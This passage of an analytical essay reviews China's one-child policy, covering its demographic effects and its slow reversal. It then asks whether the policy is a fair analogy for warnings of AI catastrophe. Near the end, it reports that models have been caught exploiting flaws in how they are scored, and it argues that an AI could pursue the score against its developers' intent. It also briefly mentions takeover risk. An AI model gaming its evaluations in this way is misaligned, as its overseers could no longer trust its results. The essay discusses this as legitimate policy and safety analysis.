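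The two-child trial in Yicheng is limited evidence. Goodkind cites fieldwork that found enforcement there was highly coercive and that the county's birth rate had been below Shanxi's average since the 1940s. The birth rate rose above the average after 2000. Population growth also depends on migration. From the mid-1980s, many villagers elsewhere could have a second child if their first was a girl, so the trial mainly changed the rules for couples whose first child was a boy.

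A fairer test compares Yicheng with a weighted mix of other Shanxi counties that had similar features before 1985. N-IUSSP's *30 years of experience of the two-child policy in Yicheng, China* reports this comparison and concludes that moving to a two-child limit probably has very little effect on births in the short term, and perhaps none in rural areas. The trial is good evidence that a two-child limit with long gaps between births would not have set off a baby boom, but it can't show what parents would have done without compulsion.

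### Missing girls and ageing

About 107 boys were born in China for every 100 girls in 1980, close to the natural ratio. By 2010 the number had risen to almost 117, according to the figures Goodkind uses. Many parents wanted at least one son, and a limit on births gave them fewer chances to have one. The rural exception concentrated the pressure to have a son on the second pregnancy, because it allowed couples whose first child was a girl to have one more child.

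Birth limits were not the only cause of the skewed sex ratio. In *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018), Almond, Li and Zhang compared counties that returned farmland to households in different years. Among children born after a first daughter, the ratio rose from about 110 boys per 100 girls before the reform to 130 four years after it. The result held up when they tested the main alternative explanation, the one-child policy.

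Nobody knows exactly how many girls are missing, because some of those counted as missing were alive but unregistered. One reading of the census data that Thornton cites puts the number at 8.5 million in 2000 and over 20 million in 2010. If 17 million births are registered in a year, with 117 boys per 100 girls, about 800,000 girls are missing compared with a normal ratio of 106. If the true ratio is 112 and parents did not register the other girls, about 350,000 of those 800,000 are alive. Later censuses can help settle the number, because a hidden girl may appear in the records when she starts school or marries.

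Even on the lower count, hundreds of thousands of girls a year were never born or did not survive. China also has a shortage of women, though estimates of surplus men in 2014 range from 20 million to 40 million.

Liang's warning about ageing has also come true. If women average 1.5 children and replacement is 2.1, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and there are only half as many grandchildren as grandparents. Researchers in China expect that within 15 years, 35 to 40 per cent of urban families will consist of one child, two parents and four grandparents, as Liang feared. Parents whose only child has died may have no one to look after them. China would have aged anyway after births fell steeply in the 1970s, but the burden of ageing would have been easier to share if there were fewer one-child families.

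### Why correction took 35 years

The 2000 census put China's fertility at 1.22, far below replacement. Officials dismissed the figure as an undercount. Yi says they revised it up to 1.8, and later raised the 2010 census figure from 1.18 to 1.63. Thornton gives the same number as Yi for 2000 and says the 2010 census showed a rate below 1.4, which is consistent with his 1.18.

The officials had some justification for revising the fertility figures upward, although Yi treats the revisions as manipulation. Parents had good reason to hide children from census takers, and the adjusted US Census Bureau estimates that Goodkind uses are also higher than the raw counts, at 1.56 for 2000 and 1.49 for 2010. But the officials adjusted too far. Even the 1.6 that China's statistics bureau published for 2005 was well below replacement, yet the family planning commission kept warning of a rebound.

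The commission had an interest in keeping the policy. In 2005 the family planning system employed more than 500,000 administrative and professional staff. Yi reports that the commission's spokesman acknowledged in 2007 that a fertility rate of 1.2 would make the policy unnecessary. In 2004 and again in 2009, leading demographers appealed to the government to loosen the limits, without success.

Forecasts of a baby boom caused further delay. Yi says that 17 official demographers expected fertility to pass 4.4 if every couple could have two children. The demographer Zhai Zhenwu and two colleagues forecast a rise to 3.0, with almost 20 million extra births in the first year. In 2013 the government cautiously allowed a second child, but only if one parent was an only child. By August 2015 just 15.4 per cent of eligible couples had applied. When the two-child limit became universal in 2016, births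 rose by about 2 million to 18.5 million, then fell to 15.2 million by 2018.

Yi's forecast was much closer, but he also overestimated births. He had predicted a fertility rate of 1.47 for 2023, and he now estimates the 2025 rate at about 0.9.

### Births today

China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, 17 per cent fewer than the year before and the lowest number since records began in 1949. The population fell for the fourth year in a row, to about 1.4 billion. Births have fallen since 2016 partly because low birth rates in the 1990s left fewer women to become mothers. A drop in fertility from roughly 1.6 to 0.9 children per woman would account for a 44 per cent fall in births. Births actually fell by 57 per cent, which implies that the number of potential mothers shrank by about a quarter.

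Thornton argues that the government is failing to raise births because its methods are suited to preventing them. It could stop births with quotas, permits and punishments, but to encourage them it needs indebted local governments to pay for childcare, employers to accept maternity leave, and couples to want children. Raising a child to 17 costs about 538,000 yuan on average, while local subsidies range from 3,000 to 60,000 yuan. One hospital with nearly 200 nurses allowed no more than three pregnancies per department at a time. In a 2023 survey of over 36,000 college students, 54 per cent did not plan to have children.

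Thornton also blames the one-child policy for making small families normal and for encouraging parents to spend heavily on a single child. That is plausible, but South Korea and Taiwan also have very low fertility, and neither ever had such a limit. The policy may have brought low fertility to China early without being the main reason it remains low.

China had about 1.25 billion people in 2000, slightly above the 1.2 billion ceiling that the one-child limit was supposed to guarantee. In Song's 1980 projections, the optimal path had fertility reaching one child per couple by 1985, but actual fertility was still about 2.7 that year and fell to around one only after the government had dropped the limit. If the United Nations projection of 770 million people in 2100 is right, China will come close to Song's "ideal" population about 20 years later than he planned, and its population will still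 be shrinking.

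## The case as a warning about forecasts of AI catastrophe

People who write about AI usually give the one-child policy a sentence or two, as an example of what governments may do when experts frighten them. They disagree about what it means for AI.

### Who uses the case

Pessimists Archive makes the bluntest comparison in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968). Ehrlich predicted famines that never came, although the world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. According to the article, India and China adopted his ideas, which led to forced sterilization and the one-child policy. The article was a response to two proposals from the spring of 2023, an open letter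 asking for a six-month halt to the training of powerful AI and Yudkowsky's call for governments to track every GPU (the type of chip that trains AI) and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Pessimists Archive argues that delay would also kill people, because AI could help to discover new drugs.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cited the policy later that year in his essay "My techno-optimism". *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the passage. Buterin writes that the "limits to growth" thesis inspired the one-child policy and India's forced sterilizations, and that such episodes make him uneasy about arguments for slowing technology. But he makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake ours. Fortune (2023) also reported that he wants more caution on AI than on other technologies. He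 is wary of rescue plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". That worry fits the one-child policy well, though he doesn't make the connection himself.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025) applies the warning to his own side. He told an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that environmentalists had done enormous damage with good intentions. One of his examples was the overpopulation movement's effect on poor countries, though he didn't name the one-child policy. He then imagined how AI safety advocates could do similar harm, such as by promoting rules that obstruct safety work or centralizing control of AI so much that a takeover becomes easier.

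Ngo asked his listeners to take his claims at about 80 per cent of their stated strength, and some readers discounted them further. One commenter rejected his charge that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and blamed the oil, gas and coal companies. When another called the account too extreme to take seriously, Ngo replied that he had been polemical on purpose, because people treat each of the movement's failures as an accident and never look for a common cause. His version of the warning has an advantage over the others because it can hold even if the forecast is true, since people with a justified fear can still choose bad remedies.

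The economist Scott Sumner writes in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that his mother took him to hear Ehrlich speak when he was young, and that Ehrlich's failure left him sceptical of population forecasts in general. He now also doubts warnings that birth rates are too low, though he admits that he can't think of a logical reason why the pessimists are wrong. A failed forecast can teach people to doubt later ones, but they still need an argument against the next warning. Sumner draws no lesson about AI rules, but he expects AI to make almost all social forecasting impossible, which should make optimists and pessimists alike less confident.

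None of these writers names Song or Greenhalgh when discussing population. They blame Ehrlich, the limits-to-growth thesis or the overpopulation movement. AIER, an American free-market research institute, does name Song in an article about Ehrlich, and dates Song's visit to Twente to seven years after Ehrlich's book. The timing doesn't show that Ehrlich influenced Song, and Greenhalgh connects Song with other books.

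### The argument and why it matters now

Most of these comparisons rely on some version of this argument:

1. Respected experts forecast a catastrophe.
2. Governments took drastic measures because of the forecast.
3. The forecast was wrong, and the measures did great harm.
4. Warnings about AI resemble the warnings about population.
5. People should therefore distrust drastic measures against AI.

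The warnings now come from prominent AI researchers as well as from outsiders like Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI could take over from people. Geoffrey Hinton, known for his early work on neural networks, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive much sooner than he had expected. Ngo describes leading researchers joining the AI safety camp "with metronomic predictability" as the technology improves.

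### Did the forecasts lead to the measures?

Song's projections probably did more to justify the one-child policy than to inspire it, because Chinese officials were already recommending one child per couple before he showed anyone the projections.

India fits the argument better. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Ehrlich's view that America should have helped India sterilize every man with three or more children, which Ehrlich called "coercion in a good cause". When India asked the World Bank for help during an economic crisis in 1975, the Bank made its support conditional on more sterilizations. The government, which had declared an emergency and was ruling without normal legal limits, gave each state a quota. Officials withheld salaries and driving licences from people without a sterilization certificate, and police picked up poor men at railway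 stations. Doctors sterilized about eight million people in two years, and Alexander thinks well under half were willing.

Ehrlich's personal influence is easy to exaggerate, even in India. Alexander counts President Lyndon Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters and says Johnson tied American aid to sterilization. But Johnson left office in January 1969, less than a year after *The Population Bomb* came out, so he almost certainly didn't get the idea from the book. Fear of overpopulation was already common among Western officials before Ehrlich made it famous.

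The case still supports a more modest claim, that an alarming forecast can help officials do something harsh they were already considering. Similarly, a government that wanted control over AI for other reasons could cite the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the risk was real.

### Failed forecasts are a selected sample

Some of Ehrlich's predictions had dates, and they failed. He expected hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s and thought England might not exist by 2000. Song's figure of 4.26 billion is harder to judge, because it was a projection and fertility didn't stay at the rate it assumed.

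If people act on a warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have been false or the action may have worked. Demographers can partly separate these explanations for China, because births also fell in countries without compulsory limits. Nobody could make a similar comparison for an AI catastrophe that would affect the whole world.

People who compare AI fears to past scares also tend to cite the ones that came to nothing. Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology, but in response he lists dangerous products that people were right to restrict or give up, including asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they would destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The warning rested largely on theory and laboratory chemistry. In 1985 scientists reported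 a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

A made-up example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose experts issued 40 serious warnings of catastrophe over a century and 10 were right. An accurate account of the ten most embarrassing failures would leave readers thinking that such warnings never come true, when one in four did. Nobody has a complete list of past warnings, so the actual rate is unknown. Even a low rate could justify inexpensive precautions, while a much higher one might not justify bombing a data centre.

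### How similar are the warnings?

Ehrlich's forecast failed because farmers grew far more food than he expected. His error is almost no evidence about whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Pessimists Archive also makes some arguments about AI itself, which do not depend on Ehrlich's failure. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superhuman AI to playing a chess computer, and the article objects that chess is bounded and easy to simulate, unlike the real world. It adds that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and doubts that anyone is close to building such a system.

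They also have to be judged on their own merits. A reader of the article replied that machines mastered chess early because it is simple, which doesn't show that they can't master harder things later. The doubt about timing looks weaker now that researchers such as Hinton have shortened their estimates.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how experts behave. Ehrlich never accepted that he had been badly wrong, and Pessimists Archive asks what date Yudkowsky would accept as a test. That is a reasonable question for anyone who predicts doom, but a date settles little if the forecaster gives only a probability. If the risk of catastrophe by that date were 30 per cent, there would still be a 70 per cent chance that none occurred. Forecasters would tell us more by saying in advance what they expect AI systems to do before that date.

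Some of that evidence now exists. Safety researchers predicted years ago that AI would learn to exploit flaws in the way people score it, and testers have since caught models doing this. Warnings about AI once rested almost entirely on reasoning about systems that nobody had built, but they now rest partly on observed behaviour.

How much such behaviour should change someone's mind depends on how likely the behaviour would be if the warnings were false. Suppose, for illustration, that one warning of catastrophe in 20 comes true, which gives odds of 1 to 19. If the behaviour is ten times as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, the odds rise to 10 to 19, or a probability of 34 per cent. If it is only twice as likely, perhaps because models that misbehave in tests are usually easy to correct, the probability is a little under 10 per cent. In the real dispute, people who agree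 about what the models did can likewise disagree about what it implies for more powerful systems.

Real observations don't guarantee a good forecast. Song's group started from real population growth but went wrong by projecting one rate forward for a century. AI forecasters could make the same mistake by extrapolating from early failures and ignoring later improvements in safety, and their critics could make it by assuming that AI will never cause a catastrophe because it hasn't yet.

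### What else the harm required

A wrong forecast alone would have done little damage in China. The harm also required coercion, a political system in which critics could not stop the policy, and a government that took decades to change course. Proposals about AI differ in how many of these conditions they would reproduce.

Limits on training large models would fall mainly on a few rich companies, which could lobby against them and challenge them in court. A pregnant villager in 1983 had no realistic way to do either. Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to the population campaigns, because airstrikes are violence and tracking every chip would require governments to monitor buyers worldwide.

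India shows how much the chance to correct a mistake matters. Indians voted out Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, and the mass campaign of forced sterilization ended after less than two years. China kept birth limits for decades, and the effects have outlasted them. Thornton writes that few reversals of reproductive policy have been "as visibly ineffective" as China's attempt to raise births again. A pause in AI development would be easier to lift, but lifting it wouldn't help anyone who had died waiting for a drug the pause had delayed.

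One commenter on Ngo's talk worried that AI safety advocates might not notice when the danger had passed, and would struggle to stay relevant. China's family planning commission similarly kept warning of a baby boom long after fertility had fallen below replacement. An expiry date on a policy offers partial protection because supporters must make their case again to renew it. Signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review the evidence at least every four years. In its Open Letter, the Party gave a 30-year horizon for the one-child limit, which lasted 35 years.

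### Was drastic action right if the forecast was reasonable?

The last footnote of Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay also contains a dialogue in which a character called Coria argues that Ehrlich "did nothing wrong", given what he knew. Coria says that population was growing quickly, that only the Green Revolution, the spread of new high-yield crops, prevented disaster, and that few forecasters thought such a rescue possible. Had Ehrlich's forecast been correct, Coria argues, only mass sterilization could have prevented catastrophe. Coria adds that Ehrlich took his case to governments, which is how societies decide when to override people's rights for the common good.

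Another character objects that this could justify anything. Coria answers that governments may sometimes do what individuals may not, such as quarantining people during an epidemic, but that they deserve blame if the results are bad. The sterilizations were bad because they caused great suffering for nothing. Coria thinks Ehrlich was mistaken but not wicked, like someone who hugs a friend and sets off an aneurysm that neither of them knew about, and that doing better next time will take more intelligence rather than more virtue.

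Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but says the problem bothers him. He finds it hard to find a position between Coria's and the view that government should do almost nothing. The dialogue is about Ehrlich and India, but anyone who supports drastic action against AI because of a forecast that seems reasonable today could use the same defence.

Coria's defence is weaker than it looks, even if Ehrlich's fear was reasonable in 1968. A government should be judged on what it could have known when it acted, which may be very different from what a forecaster knew when he wrote. The phrase "Green Revolution" also dates from 1968, and the new crops were already spreading when India's forced sterilizations peaked eight years later. China published its Open Letter after fertility had more than halved.

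Coria also assumes that the drastic measure was the only one that would work. But in China, later marriage and a two-child limit would have met the official population goal. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance if nobody acts, a mild measure cuts the risk to 10 per cent, and a harsh one cuts it to 8 per cent. The harsh measure removes only two more points of risk than the mild one, so all its extra harm has to be justified by those two points, not by the 42 its supporters may claim credit for.

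The defence also depends on a legitimate government considering the matter properly. India acted under emergency rule, and Chinese villagers had no vote on the Party's decision. These cases give opponents of drastic AI measures a reason to insist on open debate and on evidence that milder measures would fail, but not a reason to rule out drastic action whatever the evidence.

In the main text of the essay, the character Beroe argues that past atrocities should make people wary of similar acts but should rarely make an opinion unacceptable, because people who can't discuss an idea can't correct their mistakes. Alexander agrees with this part. For AI, this would mean examining a proposed ban very carefully while still listening to people who think it is necessary. The same principle would apply equally to critics who think the danger is exaggerated, as Liang Zhongtang thought the case for a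 strict one-child limit was.

### The target and what it leaves out

The one-child policy also shows that an optimisation method optimises only for the target someone sets and does not account for anything left out of the model. None of the writers above draws this lesson from the case, although it is closer to what Song did than the lesson about failed forecasts.

Suppose a planner wants each new generation to be about half as large as today's. One generation of one-child families achieves this in about 25 years, since 1.0/2.1 = 0.48. Two generations averaging 1.5 children take about 50 years and end in nearly the same place, since (1.5/2.1)² = 0.51. On the faster plan, each child has 2.1 people in the parents' generation to help support in old age, compared with 1.4 on the slower plan. A planner who considers only speed would choose the faster plan, but one who also sets a limit of 1.5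 older people per child would choose the slower one. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, and the choice depends on whether the planner takes old-age support into account.

This counts against AI developers more than against people who want to restrain them. Christiano has long worried that training will teach AI to pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and models that cheat on tests fit that worry. China's local officials are a closer parallel than Song's equations. Their careers depended on birth targets, and many met the targets by force. They understood that the targets left out women's welfare, but had little reason to act on that knowledge. An AI system might likewise understand what its developers wanted and still pursue the score, so the one-child policy partly supports fears about AI, even though critics cite it to dismiss them.

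Regulators face a milder version of the problem. If they limited only the computing power used for training, companies could comply and still build dangerous systems with better methods. But a demand to pause AI doesn't usually come from an optimisation model, so the faults of Song's model don't count against it directly.

The lesson applies most directly to governments that use a model to settle a political argument. In *Missile Science, Population Science*, Greenhalgh writes that Song used his method to "redefine the nation's population problem" before offering a solution. Leaders who accepted his definition had agreed to much of his solution before he presented it. Ngo suggests that governments might one day use AI to give "a neutral independent opinion" in political conflicts, within a system of checks and balances. Some of the officials at Chengdu also saw Song's computer as neutral.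 An AI adviser could consider far more than his equations did, but people would still have to choose its goals, and those who lost the argument would need a way to challenge that choice.
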